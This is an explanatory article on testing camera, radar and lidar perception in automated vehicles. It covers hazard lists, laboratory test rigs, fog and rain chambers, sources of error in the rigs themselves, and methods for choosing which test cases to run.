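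They then used the list to check three public test sets for stereo vision, which calculates depth from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to that task and looked for each one in the images. They found 34 in one set of indoor scenes, 57 in a newer indoor set and 76, or 26 percent, in KITTI, a widely used set of road recordings from Karlsruhe. These counts add up to 167, so at least 122 of the relevant hazards were missing from all three sets. The missing hazards included many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together, so an algorithm could rank first on all three sets without being tested on them.

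The listed hazards made the task harder. Zendel and colleagues marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms on them. The error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for whole images, while randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same rate as whole images. None of the algorithms was a neural network, so this is only indirect evidence about the networks in today's cars. The KITTI results were also erratic, because the laser scanner that supplied the ground truth was impaired by the same reflections and dark surfaces as the cameras. It covered only 37 percent of the pixels in the hazardous areas. A rig that displays computer-generated scenes avoids this problem.

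*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel et al., 2023) later extended the list to lidar and measured the effects of several hazards in a laboratory. Many camera hazards, including transparent and reflective surfaces, also degraded the lidar data. Engineers therefore can't assume that a second type of sensor will work where the first fails.

### Sorting corner cases by layer

Researchers also classify corner cases by where they arise, which helps testers decide what equipment a test needs. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) uses five levels, from single pixels to whole scenarios. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) groups these levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) also includes a method layer for cases where a learned model reaches its limits, for instance because its training data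 were incomplete.

| Layer | Examples | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dead pixel, dirt on the lens | The real camera, or software that adds the defect to an image |
| Content | Animal on the road, people on a billboard, American roads for a network trained in Europe | Single images |
| Temporal | Car accident | A sequence, in closed loop if the car's reaction matters |
| Method | Anything the training data lacked | Knowledge of the training data, or a search guided by the network's outputs |

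The method layer cuts across the other three, because a scene that people find ordinary can still be missing from the training data. Schmidt, Koerner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that scenario-based definitions are poorly suited to learned perception, and instead define corner cases by their relation to the training data. Koopman likewise counts any situation under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. Examples include people wearing shorts in winter, and high-visibility vests if the cars that collected the data avoided roadworks.

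On this view, networks trained on different data need different hazard lists, and engineers should begin by checking what each network's training data contains. This is hard because labels usually record that an object is a pedestrian, but not what the pedestrian is wearing.

### Ways a camera can fail

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci) lists 26 vehicle camera failures by component, which engineers can use as a starting point for testing the sensor layer. The lens can crack, ice over or collect rain. The camera body can overheat or let in water. The Bayer filter, a mosaic of colour filters over the sensor, can fail and leave an image without correct colours. The image sensor can develop dead pixels, and the image processor can stop removing noise or colour fringes. Some of these are faults under ISO 26262, while rain on a working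 lens falls under ISO 21448, but a test rig can reproduce either kind.

Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software that imitates most of the failures that leave a usable image, in 130 versions of varying type and strength. They applied it to KITTI images and ran six car detectors on the results. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses cars or reports ones that don't exist. Up to 500 dead pixels lowered the score by at most 4 percentage points. At one blur setting, no detector scored above 60 percent, although a person could still make out the cars. With the colour removed, all four single-camera detectors scored below 10 percent. At least three of them had scored between 87 and 89 percent on clean images.

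An expert ranking hazards by eye might have put colour loss near the bottom, because people easily recognise cars in black-and-white photographs. The catalogue also doesn't show how often each failure occurs. Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data for rating the risks.

### Finding unlisted conditions in recorded data

A list may also omit conditions that already appear in a company's recordings. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find them using a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The researchers tested the method on a lidar system that sometimes missed vehicles. Two experts drew the initial diagram, in which the system misses more vehicles when they are hidden behind something or cut off at the edge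 of the view, or when there are reflections. In the diagram, weather affects reflections by changing the road surface and the light.

The probabilities come from 80 percent of the data, by counting:

probability of a miss under given conditions = missed vehicles under those conditions / all vehicles under those conditions.

If the recordings contained 200 largely hidden vehicles without reflections and the system missed 60 of them, the table would show a miss rate of 0.3 for that combination. The finished table ranks every combination of the listed conditions by how badly perception performs.

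The method uses the other 20 percent of the data to find conditions that the experts left out. It calculates how improbable each vehicle's outcome was according to the table, and flags the outcome if no more than about 5 percent of outcomes in the first part of the data were at least as improbable. In a scene with 20 vehicles, chance alone should produce about one flag. The experts look for an explanation when a scene has more flags than expected by chance.

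In Adee and colleagues' round on missed vehicles, the experts examined 62 scenes and saw a possible new condition in 33. Dense traffic and vehicle dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each. Five scenes contained cars loaded on a trailer, which experts using guide words in a meeting might never have thought of. Eight contained labelling errors in the ground truth, so some of the apparent perception failures were not real.

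Adee and colleagues then changed the diagram, recalculated the table and recounted the unexplained scenes. A fall in that number suggests the new diagram fits the data better.

| Change to the diagram | Change in unexplained scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of a vehicle is hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
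| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Being cut off at the edge no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The urban result was inconclusive because nearly all the data came from highways, with 199,645 data points against 863 from towns. (Elsewhere the paper puts the whole data set at around 20,000 instances, without explaining the difference.)

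A better fit doesn't prove that dense traffic causes misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing factor could explain the link. Recordings can't easily settle this, since vehicles in dense traffic also hide one another, but a controlled test can. Engineers could keep one vehicle fully visible, place two or twenty others around it, and compare the misses. A rig is therefore better for finding out which of the conditions suggested by recorded data matter.

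### Hazards that someone arranges

All these hazards arise by accident, but attackers can exploit the same weaknesses. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the car industry's standard safety and security assessments. Analysts describe the perception system once and then list accidental hazards and deliberate threats side by side. They rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control. They rate a threat by its impact and how feasible the attack is. They then derive safety goals from the hazards and countermeasures from the threats.

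Pavlitska and colleagues applied this to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing demands, opaque reasoning, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. They rated poor generalisation and sensitivity as high security risks. Implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, seemed a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security one. The ratings are based on the three researchers' judgement, not on incident data, so they are a reasonable way to order a test list but do not measure risk.

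The main effect of including security in a rig's hazard list is that a hazard can no longer be left out because it is rare. For example, a sticker can make a network classify a road as empty when there is a vehicle on it. Hardly any car will encounter such a sticker by chance, but an attacker can print one, so it belongs on the list.

### From a yellow jacket to a test grid

Koopman reports that his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained on scenes with rain or roadworks, where people wear such clothing. Koopman says a network with that gap may treat anything yellow as a road sign. The simulation company Ansys reports a similar failure in a detector that recognised pedestrians along a city street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest.

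In the guide-word method, the location is the object. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger name texture, position and reflectance among an object's parameters, and colour fits most naturally under texture. The complete entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location and parameter | Object, texture (colour of clothing) |
| Guide word | Other than |
| Meaning | The clothing has a colour that the training images associate with something other than people |
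| Consequence | The network gives the person a low score or labels the person a sign |
| Hazard | The pedestrian is absent from the object list, and the car doesn't brake |

Koopman's explanation is plausible, but there are others. Rain may blur the figure, a long raincoat may hide the legs, or the jacket may blend into a yellow background. The test should vary these separately so that each explanation predicts a different pattern of misses. The levels below are illustrative:

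| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Jacket colour | Grey, red, orange, yellow, yellow-green |
| Rain | None, light, heavy |
| Distance | 15, 30, 45 and 60 metres |
| Background | Plain road, foliage, yellow signs, roadworks |

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall appears 120 pixels high at 15 metres and 30 pixels high at 60 metres. The jacket has the same cut in every test condition, so a raincoat would need a separate test. If the network misses yellow jackets in all weathers, the colour is probably the cause. If it misses jackets of every colour in heavy rain, the rain is probably the cause. If it misses only yellow jackets, and only in heavy rain, the cause is the combination of colour and rain.

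The grid has 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 240 combinations. Changing one parameter at a time would take far fewer tests but could mislead. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) report IIHS track tests of reflective clothing in which the brightest street lighting raised one car's average speed reduction from 30 to 84 percent when the dummy wore black. Lighting made little difference when the dummy wore white, and the car never slowed when the dummy wore black with reflective strips. Engineers who tested only black clothing would have concluded that street lighting largely solves the problem.

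Engineers also need a pass criterion before they run the rig. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road. It covers 7 metres before braking and 19 metres while braking, so it must detect the person at least 26 metres away. A reasonable criterion would then require the network to detect at least 99 percent of people at 15 and 30 metres. At 45 and 60 metres, where small figures are hard to detect in any colour, the detection rate for yellow should be no lower than for grey.

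The 99 percent has to hold for each combination separately. A network that missed everyone in a yellow jacket in heavy rain, but no one else, would still detect 93 percent of people at the two shorter distances, because those cases make up only 8 of the 120 combinations. By the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, showing 99 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 images per combination without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That comes to about 36,000 images for 120 combinations, compared with the 167 trials Kidd and Spivey ran with real cars. The images should differ in pose, build and position so that they don't just repeat one result.

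The criterion should cover the network's output as well as the car's behaviour. In simulated drives by Ceccarelli and Secci, a car whose camera produced a completely black image still completed some runs on straight roads because nothing happened to be in the way.

### Hazards that no list contains

A team can test every entry on its list and still miss hazards that nobody thought of. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, so the results depend heavily on the analysts. A list also goes out of date. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which the makers of many data sets did not foresee. A network trained on such data would generally label the rider a pedestrian, and planning software might then predict walking pace for someone moving much faster.

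HAZOP has a more basic limitation when applied to neural networks. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the method assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. A person in a yellow coat on a rainy day fits the design intent and deviates only from the training images, and people can't detect that deviation by looking at the scene.

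People write hazard lists in terms they understand, such as rain, clothing and distance, while a network responds to pixels. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so any description in human terms leaves out details that may matter to the network. The car detectors that failed without colour relied on a cue that people don't need. A network might equally rely on the texture of asphalt or the noise pattern of one camera model, which nobody would think to list as a parameter. Automated searches guided by the network's outputs instead of a list can find some of these failures.

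Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in varied real-world conditions, not just on test tracks or in synthetic scenes, because real recordings also capture details that nobody specified. Zendel and colleagues likewise intend their list to grow with experience from systems in operation. For example, it could have gained an entry for yellow clothing after Koopman's team found that failure.

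## Building an automated laboratory rig

To run a grid such as the one for yellow jackets, engineers need a machine that shows a perception system thousands of scenes, records its outputs and scores them without an operator present. Such a rig has seven parts: a source of scenes, a way to get them into the sensor, the device under test, simulated signals from the rest of the car, a recorder, the ground truth, and a controller that runs one case after another.

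### From scene to score

*Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* (2021) describes most of these parts in a rig at AGH University in Kraków. The scenes come from recorded video or from CARLA, a driving simulator. Recorded video shows real light and clothing, whereas simulated clothing is only as realistic as its 3D model. But engineers can change almost anything in the simulator, including details they can't change in a recording, such as the colour of a jacket.

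The rig plays the scene on a monitor. An aluminium frame holds the device under test, a Mobileye 6 camera, in a calibrated position in front of the screen. The camera is a driver-assistance product for cars that lack a built-in system. It normally receives the car's speed and the state of its indicators, brake lights and high beam over the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units. On the rig, a program generates these messages. A second CAN channel carries the camera's detections to the recorder, which is possible because the AGH team's camera broadcasts what it detects. With a unit that outputs only warnings, testers could not tell whether a missing warning meant that the camera had failed to detect the pedestrian.

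The controller is an automation program that engineers normally use on engine test benches. It turns on the camera, starts the logs, plays the scene and stores every detection with a timestamp. The AGH team used the rig to check timing and lane keeping, so a search for perception failures would also need ground truth and automatic scoring.

A simulator supplies the ground truth for its scenes. In *Automated Driving Sensor Testing Vehicle*, which used a test track, Hohl, Milojevic and colleagues (2021) had to establish where the object was at every moment of each run, often by hand. Simulator labels still need one conversion on a screen rig, because the camera films the monitor from a certain distance and angle, which gives a pedestrian's box different coordinates in the filmed image than in the rendered one.

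*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) classifies each element of a test bench separately as simulated, emulated or real, which is more precise than calling the whole bench "hardware-in-the-loop". For a camera, the main choice is whether to feed the scene in front of the lens or behind the sensor.

### A screen in front of the lens

Pointing the camera at a screen keeps its lens, image sensor and exposure control in the test, so a dark scene produces real blur or noise. IPG Automotive's *Camera-in-the-Loop* uses a monitor or a projector for this. dSPACE (2022) puts the camera and monitor in a closed, dark box to keep out reflections.

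The monitor can't reproduce the brightness range of a road. According to NI's *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* (2023), modern sensors combine several readings into a 20-bit image, which has about a million brightness levels. An ordinary monitor has 256 levels per colour, and its white is roughly a thousand times as bright as its black. It can show the low sun as a white disc, but the disc is too dim to cause the same glare in a lens, so a rig of this kind is poorly suited to testing for glare.

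The monitor's resolution also limits how much detail the camera can record. If a camera 3,840 pixels wide films a monitor 1,920 pixels wide, a pedestrian who fills 40 rows of the sensor occupies only 20 rows of the screen. The two pixel grids can also interfere and produce stripes that would not appear on a real road. If the monitor refreshes too slowly, the camera may capture a half-drawn picture, which causes flicker. The AGH team recommends a refresh rate at least twice the camera's frame rate, and 60 Hz was enough for its camera.

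Vehicle cameras focus on distant objects, so a screen half a metre away is blurred unless engineers add a lens. dSPACE offers interchangeable lenses for different cameras. The screen is also flat, which matters little to software that infers distance from apparent size, but a stereo camera would measure everything on the screen as half a metre away.

When software estimates distance from apparent size, the screen must be carefully aligned with the camera. On a screen half a metre from the lens, the image of a 1.8-metre-tall man 45 metres away has to be 20 millimetres tall. If the screen is 1 centimetre too close, he appears 2 percent larger and the software places him at 44.1 metres. An engineer who didn't know the screen was misplaced would blame the network for the 90-centimetre error.

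### Injecting images behind the sensor

Direct data injection avoids all these limits. The simulator calculates the raw image that the sensor would have produced, and an interface board sends it to the control unit in the format used on the camera cable. Because this method bypasses the lens and sensor, glare, dirt and noise appear only if somebody has modelled them.

A production control unit accepts a video stream only if it passes certain checks. NI explains that a safety-critical unit has to detect a broken camera and hand control back to the driver. Its software may check a counter that rises with every frame, a checksum that exposes corrupted data, and a few lines in each image that contain the sensor's current settings. An ordinary recording fails these checks, so the unit switches to a safe state and shuts the function down. A scoring program that doesn't account for this could log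 thousands of missed pedestrians.

Suppliers offer a special software build, called HIL mode, that turns the checks off. Testers can use it to study the network, but no customer's car will run this software, and the monitoring functions go untested. Testers can instead emulate the sensor by generating valid counters, checksums and settings in real time. An emulator can also insert deliberate errors to test whether the unit detects them.

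Exposure control needs a connection in the opposite direction, from the control unit back to the simulator. When the simulated car enters a tunnel, the control unit measures the brightness of the dark frame and sends a command for a longer exposure or more gain. An injection rig has no sensor to receive the command, so the interface has to pass it to the simulator, which renders the following frames with the new setting. In Vector's *Injection of Virtual Images*, gain commands return to the camera model over I2C, a simple control link between chips. Without this return path, the unit would keep sending commands that had no effect on the image. A recorded drive can't respond to the commands either, because the original camera fixed the exposure during recording.

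### Vehicle signals and a common clock

The simulated vehicle signals must match the scene. The AGH camera calculates how far ahead it can detect the lane markings only while the speed signal is above zero, so part of its output would disappear if the speed message were missing. It also uses the speed to calculate the time to a collision, which is 3.2 seconds for a man 45 metres ahead at 50 km/h. If the speed signal is still 30 km/h from the previous test case, the camera calculates 5.4 seconds instead, and the resulting late warning would look like a perception failure.

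The detections and the ground truth need timestamps from the same clock, or from clocks whose difference is known. The AGH team tested this with a looped video of two speed-limit signs. Over 30 minutes, the camera reported 408 sign detections, each timed by the controller's clock and a reference clock. Sending, receiving and logging should have delayed the controller's timestamps by at most 3 milliseconds. Instead, they ran ahead of the reference clock by a margin that grew to about 31 milliseconds, because the clocks drifted apart by 1.056 milliseconds per minute. After the team corrected for the drift, every timestamp was within the 3-millisecond limit.

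That drift is harmless over half an hour but not when a rig runs unattended for much longer. Suppose a pedestrian 45 metres away walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, he moves 33 pixels per second. If his box is 16 pixels wide, a sideways error of just over 5 pixels lowers the IoU below 0.5. At the AGH rate, drift causes an error that large after about two and a half hours, and from then on the rig would mark correct detections of him as misses. After 24 hours the clocks would differ by 1.5 seconds. Resetting them before every case prevents the drift from building up.

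Closed-loop tests are more sensitive to delay. The AGH camera sent new lane data every 60 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres in that time. A simple steering program kept the simulated car in its lane up to about that speed. Above it, the car swung from side to side and missed sharper bends. The paper gives the program's simplified lane model as the main cause, but also suggests that the 60-millisecond interval may be too long. Engineers have to rule out delays in the rig before they attribute such a failure to perception.

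When a rig tests several sensors together, their stimuli must be synchronised. Rohde & Schwarz's *More freedom, less complexity* describes a car on a roller bench, where one simulation controls both the camera's images and the radar's echoes. If the echoes arrive 100 milliseconds late at 50 km/h, the two sensors' positions for the same pedestrian differ by 1.4 metres, and the software that merges their data may register two people.

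### Artificial radar echoes

A radar target simulator receives the radar's own signal, changes it and sends it back as if it had bounced off an object. Diewald, Nuss and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrary Angle of Arrival in Radar Target Simulation*, give the three changes it has to make:

- A delay of 2*R* / *c* sets the distance *R*, where *c* is the speed of light.
- A frequency shift of 2*fv* / *c* sets the approach speed *v* for a radar with frequency *f*.
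- An amplitude proportional to √*σ* / *R*² sets how large the object appears, where *σ* measures how strongly it reflects.

The radar echo from a man 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h has a total delay of 300 nanoseconds and, for a 77 GHz radar, a Doppler shift of about 7.1 kHz. If the simulator's antennas are 1 metre from the radar, the signal spends 7 nanoseconds in the air, so the electronics have to add the other 293.

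Direction is harder to imitate because each antenna sits at a fixed angle. Switching from one antenna to the next makes a simulated crossing pedestrian jump sideways. Diewald and colleagues instead send the echo from two neighbouring antennas at once and adjust their relative strength, so that the radar detects a single target somewhere between them. The two waves must arrive in step. If one antenna is a quarter of a wavelength too far back, just under 1 millimetre, the echoes cancel out. A calibration run corrects for this by trying slightly different delays until the angle error is smallest. Some error remains because the antennas are so close to the radar that their waves arrive differently from those of a distant object.

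Such echoes are much less cluttered than those on a road. Aust, Amano and colleagues (2023) point out in *VIVID* that even an otherwise empty motorway is complicated for radar because guardrails and the ground reflect its signal. A rig that simulates a few clean targets can test whether the radar detects and tracks them, but not whether it can pick them out of that clutter.

Lidar is even harder to stimulate, since the simulator would have to return light pulses with extremely short delays. The AGH team bypassed the sensor and injected simulated distance measurements into the processing computer. The team added random errors of up to 3 centimetres because the simulated measurements were unrealistically perfect, but most of the vehicles still appeared box-shaped.

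### Real fog and rain indoors

Fog and rain affect cameras, lidar and radar differently, so some laboratories produce fog and rain for testing. In *WP3 State of the Art and Inventory of the Existing Situation*, Régnier, Kalouguine and colleagues found only seven suitable sites worldwide that were open to outside users, five of them indoors. The best documented is PAVIN in Clermont-Ferrand, which belongs to the French public agency Cerema. Its hall was 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2.2 metres high until Cerema replaced it with a larger one, scheduled to open in October 2024.

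Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, used the old hall to measure how repeatable such tests are. They built a street scene with a parked car, trees and signs, and filmed 100 differently dressed pedestrians walking through it in clear air, medium fog and dense fog. They ran YOLOv3, a widely used detection network, on the daytime images. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, its score (a form of average precision, where 1 is perfect) was 0.65 in clear air, 0.56 in medium fog and 0.08 in dense fog.

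In dense fog, pedestrians in the far half of the scene were not visible in the ordinary images. To create the ground truth, the researchers labelled these pedestrians on images from a thermal camera and transferred the boxes to the ordinary images.

They set the medium fog to a visibility of 23 metres, but it drifted between 19 and 26. Visibility here is the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent. In uniform fog with visibility *V*, the share of contrast left at distance *d* is e^(−3.0 *d* / *V*). The table applies this to a pedestrian at the back of the scene, 18 metres from the camera, using the middle of each range:

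| Measured visibility | Contrast left at 18 metres | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 metres | 7 percent | 0.50 |
| 22 metres | 9 percent | 0.54 |
| 23 metres | 10 percent | 0.59 |
| 24–26 metres | 12 percent | 0.64 |

Segonne and Duthon consider the effect limited, because three-quarters of the images were within about 8 percent of the score at 23 metres. That may be good enough to show that fog is harmful. But the scores at a single fog setting span 0.14, more than the 0.09 difference between clear air and medium fog. Some of that spread may come from different pedestrians and positions. Even so, anyone comparing two versions of a network in the chamber should use images taken at the same measured visibility. This is possible because PAVIN's instruments record visibility and rainfall once a second, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020).

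Rain settings are even less reliable. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites calibration measurements from PAVIN and from CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt. A setting of 175 millimetres per hour produced about 139 at PAVIN, and a setting of 50 produced about 31 at CARISSMA's outdoor rain field. Rain also varies within the test area. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. At one setting, one path through the area was equivalent to 11.5 millimetres per hour of real rain and another to 8.3. They recommend describing a test by the rain along the line between sensor and target rather than by the machine's setting.

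### What 5,760 cases a day amount to

If each case lasts 10 seconds and the rig takes 5 seconds to reset, it completes four cases a minute, or 5,760 in 24 hours. The 36,000 images for the two shorter distances in the yellow-jacket grid would take 6.25 days if each were a separate case. A weather chamber is slower. According to Régnier and colleagues, PAVIN could sustain its heaviest rain for up to 9 minutes, enough for 36 cases.

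A car driving day and night at an average of 25 mph covers 600 miles, or about 970 kilometres, in 24 hours. In the earlier hypothetical example, it meets a pedestrian in reflective clothing at night once every 2,000 kilometres, or roughly every two days. The rig could show its camera 5,760 such pedestrians in one day. The car would take about 32 years to meet that many, but the day in the laboratory is not equivalent to those years of driving.

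The rig's cases are far from independent because they share one camera, one screen and one library of 3D models. If the library has 15 pedestrians, each appears 384 times a day. Segonne and Duthon found that such repetition adds little. Discarding 19 of every 20 video frames typically changed their overall scores by only about 1 percent. The number of different people mattered far more. With two pedestrians, the score varied by about 30 percent depending on which two they picked, and they needed 15 to bring this variation below 10 percent.

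The two counts also measure different things. A day of testing on the rig gives very strong evidence about a suspected weakness, but almost none about how common it is on the road or what else might go wrong. Finding out whether the failures recur with a real car also takes separate tests.

### Faults in the rig itself

An unattended rig can repeat its own mistake thousands of times overnight and report it as a weakness of the network. Each likely fault leaves a recognisable pattern, and engineers can check for it with a control run, a test whose correct result they already know or can compare:

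| Rig fault | How it shows | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| Timing drift | Scores for moving objects worsen hour by hour, while those for still objects hold | Replay a case in which a sign appears suddenly, and check that the delay before detection stays the same |
| Screen artefact | Failures depend on the monitor, its brightness or the position on the screen | Inject the same frames directly, then repeat the case on a different monitor |
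| Stale tracker state | The result of a case depends on the case before it | Run the same cases in reverse order and again after a restart |
| Labelling error | The network "misses" people whom nobody could see, or its boxes differ from the labels in a regular way | Have someone label a sample of filmed images without seeing the existing labels |
| Unit in its safe state | All detections stop at once | Show an easy scene that the unit has always handled correctly |

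Screen artefacts are the hardest of these to separate from real failures. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in a striped jacket on the monitor. If it also misses the injected version, the screen isn't the cause. If it detects the injected version, the monitor may have distorted the stripes, or the weakness may be in the lens or sensor, which injection bypasses. A second monitor with a different pixel grid helps engineers tell which. If they are still unsure, they can hang a real striped jacket in front of the camera.

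Tracker state can go stale because a tracker keeps an object on its list for a short time after the network loses it. If one case ends with a pedestrian on the left and the next begins with another in the same place, the tracker may carry over the old entry and hide a late detection. The camera's exposure can also carry over, so that a night scene after a bright one starts out too dark. The 5-second reset is meant to clear both, for example by showing an empty road. To check whether it is long enough, engineers can run 200 cases twice in the same order and once in reverse. The difference between the two identical runs is the normal variation in results. If the reversed run differs from them by clearly more than that, the reset is too short.

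Labelling errors include accurate labels that follow a different rule from the network's. Segonne and Duthon drew each box around the pedestrian and anything they carried, such as a snowboard or an open umbrella. In clear air, YOLOv3 scored 0.74 for people without such objects and 0.48 for people with large ones, and Segonne and Duthon treat the lower score as a weakness of the network. But they asked the network only for boxes of the class "person", and a box that correctly encloses a person without the snowboard overlaps poorly with their label. When they lowered the IoU needed to pass to 0.5, the scores were 0.93 and 0.83. Much of the apparent weakness may therefore come from the labelling rule. Scoring the same detections against boxes around the person alone would show how much.

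All these faults are easier to trace in a simple scene. Aust and colleagues recommend testing one effect at a time, starting with standard targets in a laboratory, and adding complexity only once the results are correct. For a new rig, that could mean starting with one stationary pedestrian on an empty road, then adding movement, other traffic and finally rain.

Controls take up some of the day's capacity, but the rig still completes 5,472 test cases a day if every twentieth case is a control. When a control fails, engineers have to repeat only the cases run since that control last passed.

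## Choosing the cases the rig runs

Even at 5,760 cases a day, a rig can run only a small fraction of the cases a hazard list suggests. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes the number of possible driving scenarios as virtually infinite. Testers therefore have to decide which ones to run and how to judge what they leave out. The best choice depends on whether they want to find a weakness, explain it or estimate how often it will matter on the road.

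Take a rig that shows the camera one pedestrian at a time, with three factors that engineers can vary:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Fog | None, thin (visibility 150 metres), thick (visibility 60 metres) |
| Distance | 15, 30 and 45 metres |
| Clothing | Grey coat, yellow jacket, reflective vest |

Suppose the network misses 40 percent of people in yellow jackets at 45 metres in thick fog but detects nearly everyone else, and nobody knows this yet. This fog leaves about 10 percent of the contrast at that distance, so a human viewer could still see the person.

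### Full grids and covering arrays

A full grid contains every combination, here 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With 300 different images of each, the rig runs 8,100 cases in about 34 hours. The weak combination would show about 120 misses in 300 and the other 26 few or none, so engineers could tell that the jacket, the fog and the distance cause misses only together. A grid is the best choice when there are few factors and engineers want to explain a failure. Ten factors with five levels each make 9.8 million combinations, and the rig would need more than four and a half years to run each one once.

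Engineers can cut the number drastically if they only need to cover combinations of a few factors at a time. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes the tool for this, a covering array. It is a minimal list of tests that includes every combination of levels for any *t* factors. With *t* = 2 the list covers every pair, and nine cases are enough for the example:

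| | 15 metres | 30 metres | 45 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fog** | Yellow jacket | Grey coat | Reflective vest |
| **Thin fog** | Grey coat | Reflective vest | Yellow jacket |
| **Thick fog** | Reflective vest | Yellow jacket | Grey coat |

Each kind of clothing appears once in every row and once in every column. Each case covers three of the 27 pairs of levels. *ComOpT* (2021) builds such a list one case at a time, choosing each new case to cover as many of the remaining pairs as possible. After a grey coat at 15 metres in thin fog, a case that changes only the clothing adds two new pairs, while one that changes all three factors adds three. The savings grow with the number of factors. For ten factors with five levels each, fewer than 50 cases can cover every pair.

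*Requirements-driven Test Generation* cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to reveal more than 90 percent of software failures. That figure comes from software in general and may not hold for neural networks. In the example, the nine cases miss the weakness because they include a yellow jacket in thick fog only at 30 metres. Even if the list included the weak combination, a single run would probably miss the weakness, since the network detects 60 percent of those pedestrians. Showing ten different pedestrians in each combination would reduce the chance of missing it to 0.6 percent. Covering arrays are best for a first pass over many factors, when engineers don't yet know which ones matter.

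### Random draws

Grids and covering arrays test only the levels that engineers picked. If the network failed only between 33 and 42 metres, and no level fell in that range, neither method would reveal the failure. Many factors have no natural levels. *EpiTESTER* (2023), for example, varies a simulator's fog density from 0 to 100 and the sun's angle from −90 to 90 degrees, so the number of possible scenes is infinite.

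With random sampling, a program draws a value for each factor from its whole range. If a weakness fills a share *s* of the test space, the chance that *n* draws hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If a weakness fills 1 percent of the test space, 300 random draws have a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once, whether there are three factors or thirty. Random draws are therefore a good check on a hazard team's assumptions about which combinations matter. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* recommends them as a supplement to covering arrays for the same reason.

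Small random samples tend to leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling reduces them by dividing each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are cases and using each slice once. For example, if 20 cases each place a pedestrian at a distance between 15 and 45 metres, each 1.5-metre slice is used in one case.

Engineers also have to choose the probability of drawing each case. If they draw all fog densities equally often, the share of misses is the failure rate across the test space, not on the road. Drawing cases in the proportions of real traffic gives a direct estimate of the real failure rate, *m* / *n* for *m* failures in *n* encounters. But then nearly every case shows a pedestrian in clear air, and the rig mostly runs scenes that the network handles well.

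Testers can combine these methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a sequence in which testers start with combinations of parameter ranges, draw exact values within them according to real-world probabilities, cluster the resulting cases, and run only the centre of each cluster. The last step saves runs but discards the odd cases at the edges, which may be the most useful for finding failures.

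### Searching towards a failure

Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next cases. It needs a score for how close the network came to failing, because a hit or miss alone doesn't show which changes bring the network closer to failure. In the fog example, the score can be the network's confidence that the figure is a pedestrian, where anything below 0.5 counts as a miss.

A popular method is the genetic algorithm. The program starts with, say, 20 random cases. It repeatedly picks a few at random and keeps the one with the lowest detection confidence as a "parent". It then mixes the settings of two parents, perhaps the fog of one with the distance of the other, and changes some values slightly. The rig runs the 20 new cases, and the program keeps those with the lowest confidence, old or new, for the next round. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*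 (2021) applied this method to Baidu's driving software Apollo but left out the mixing step, which could have put the parameters in the wrong order.

The lowest-scoring case might develop like this (the figures are invented):

| Round | Visibility | Distance | Clothing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 metres | 33 metres | Yellow jacket | 0.71 |
| 4 | 90 metres | 38 metres | Yellow jacket | 0.60 |
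| 7 | 70 metres | 42 metres | Yellow jacket | 0.52 |
| 9 | 62 metres | 45 metres | Yellow jacket | 0.44 |

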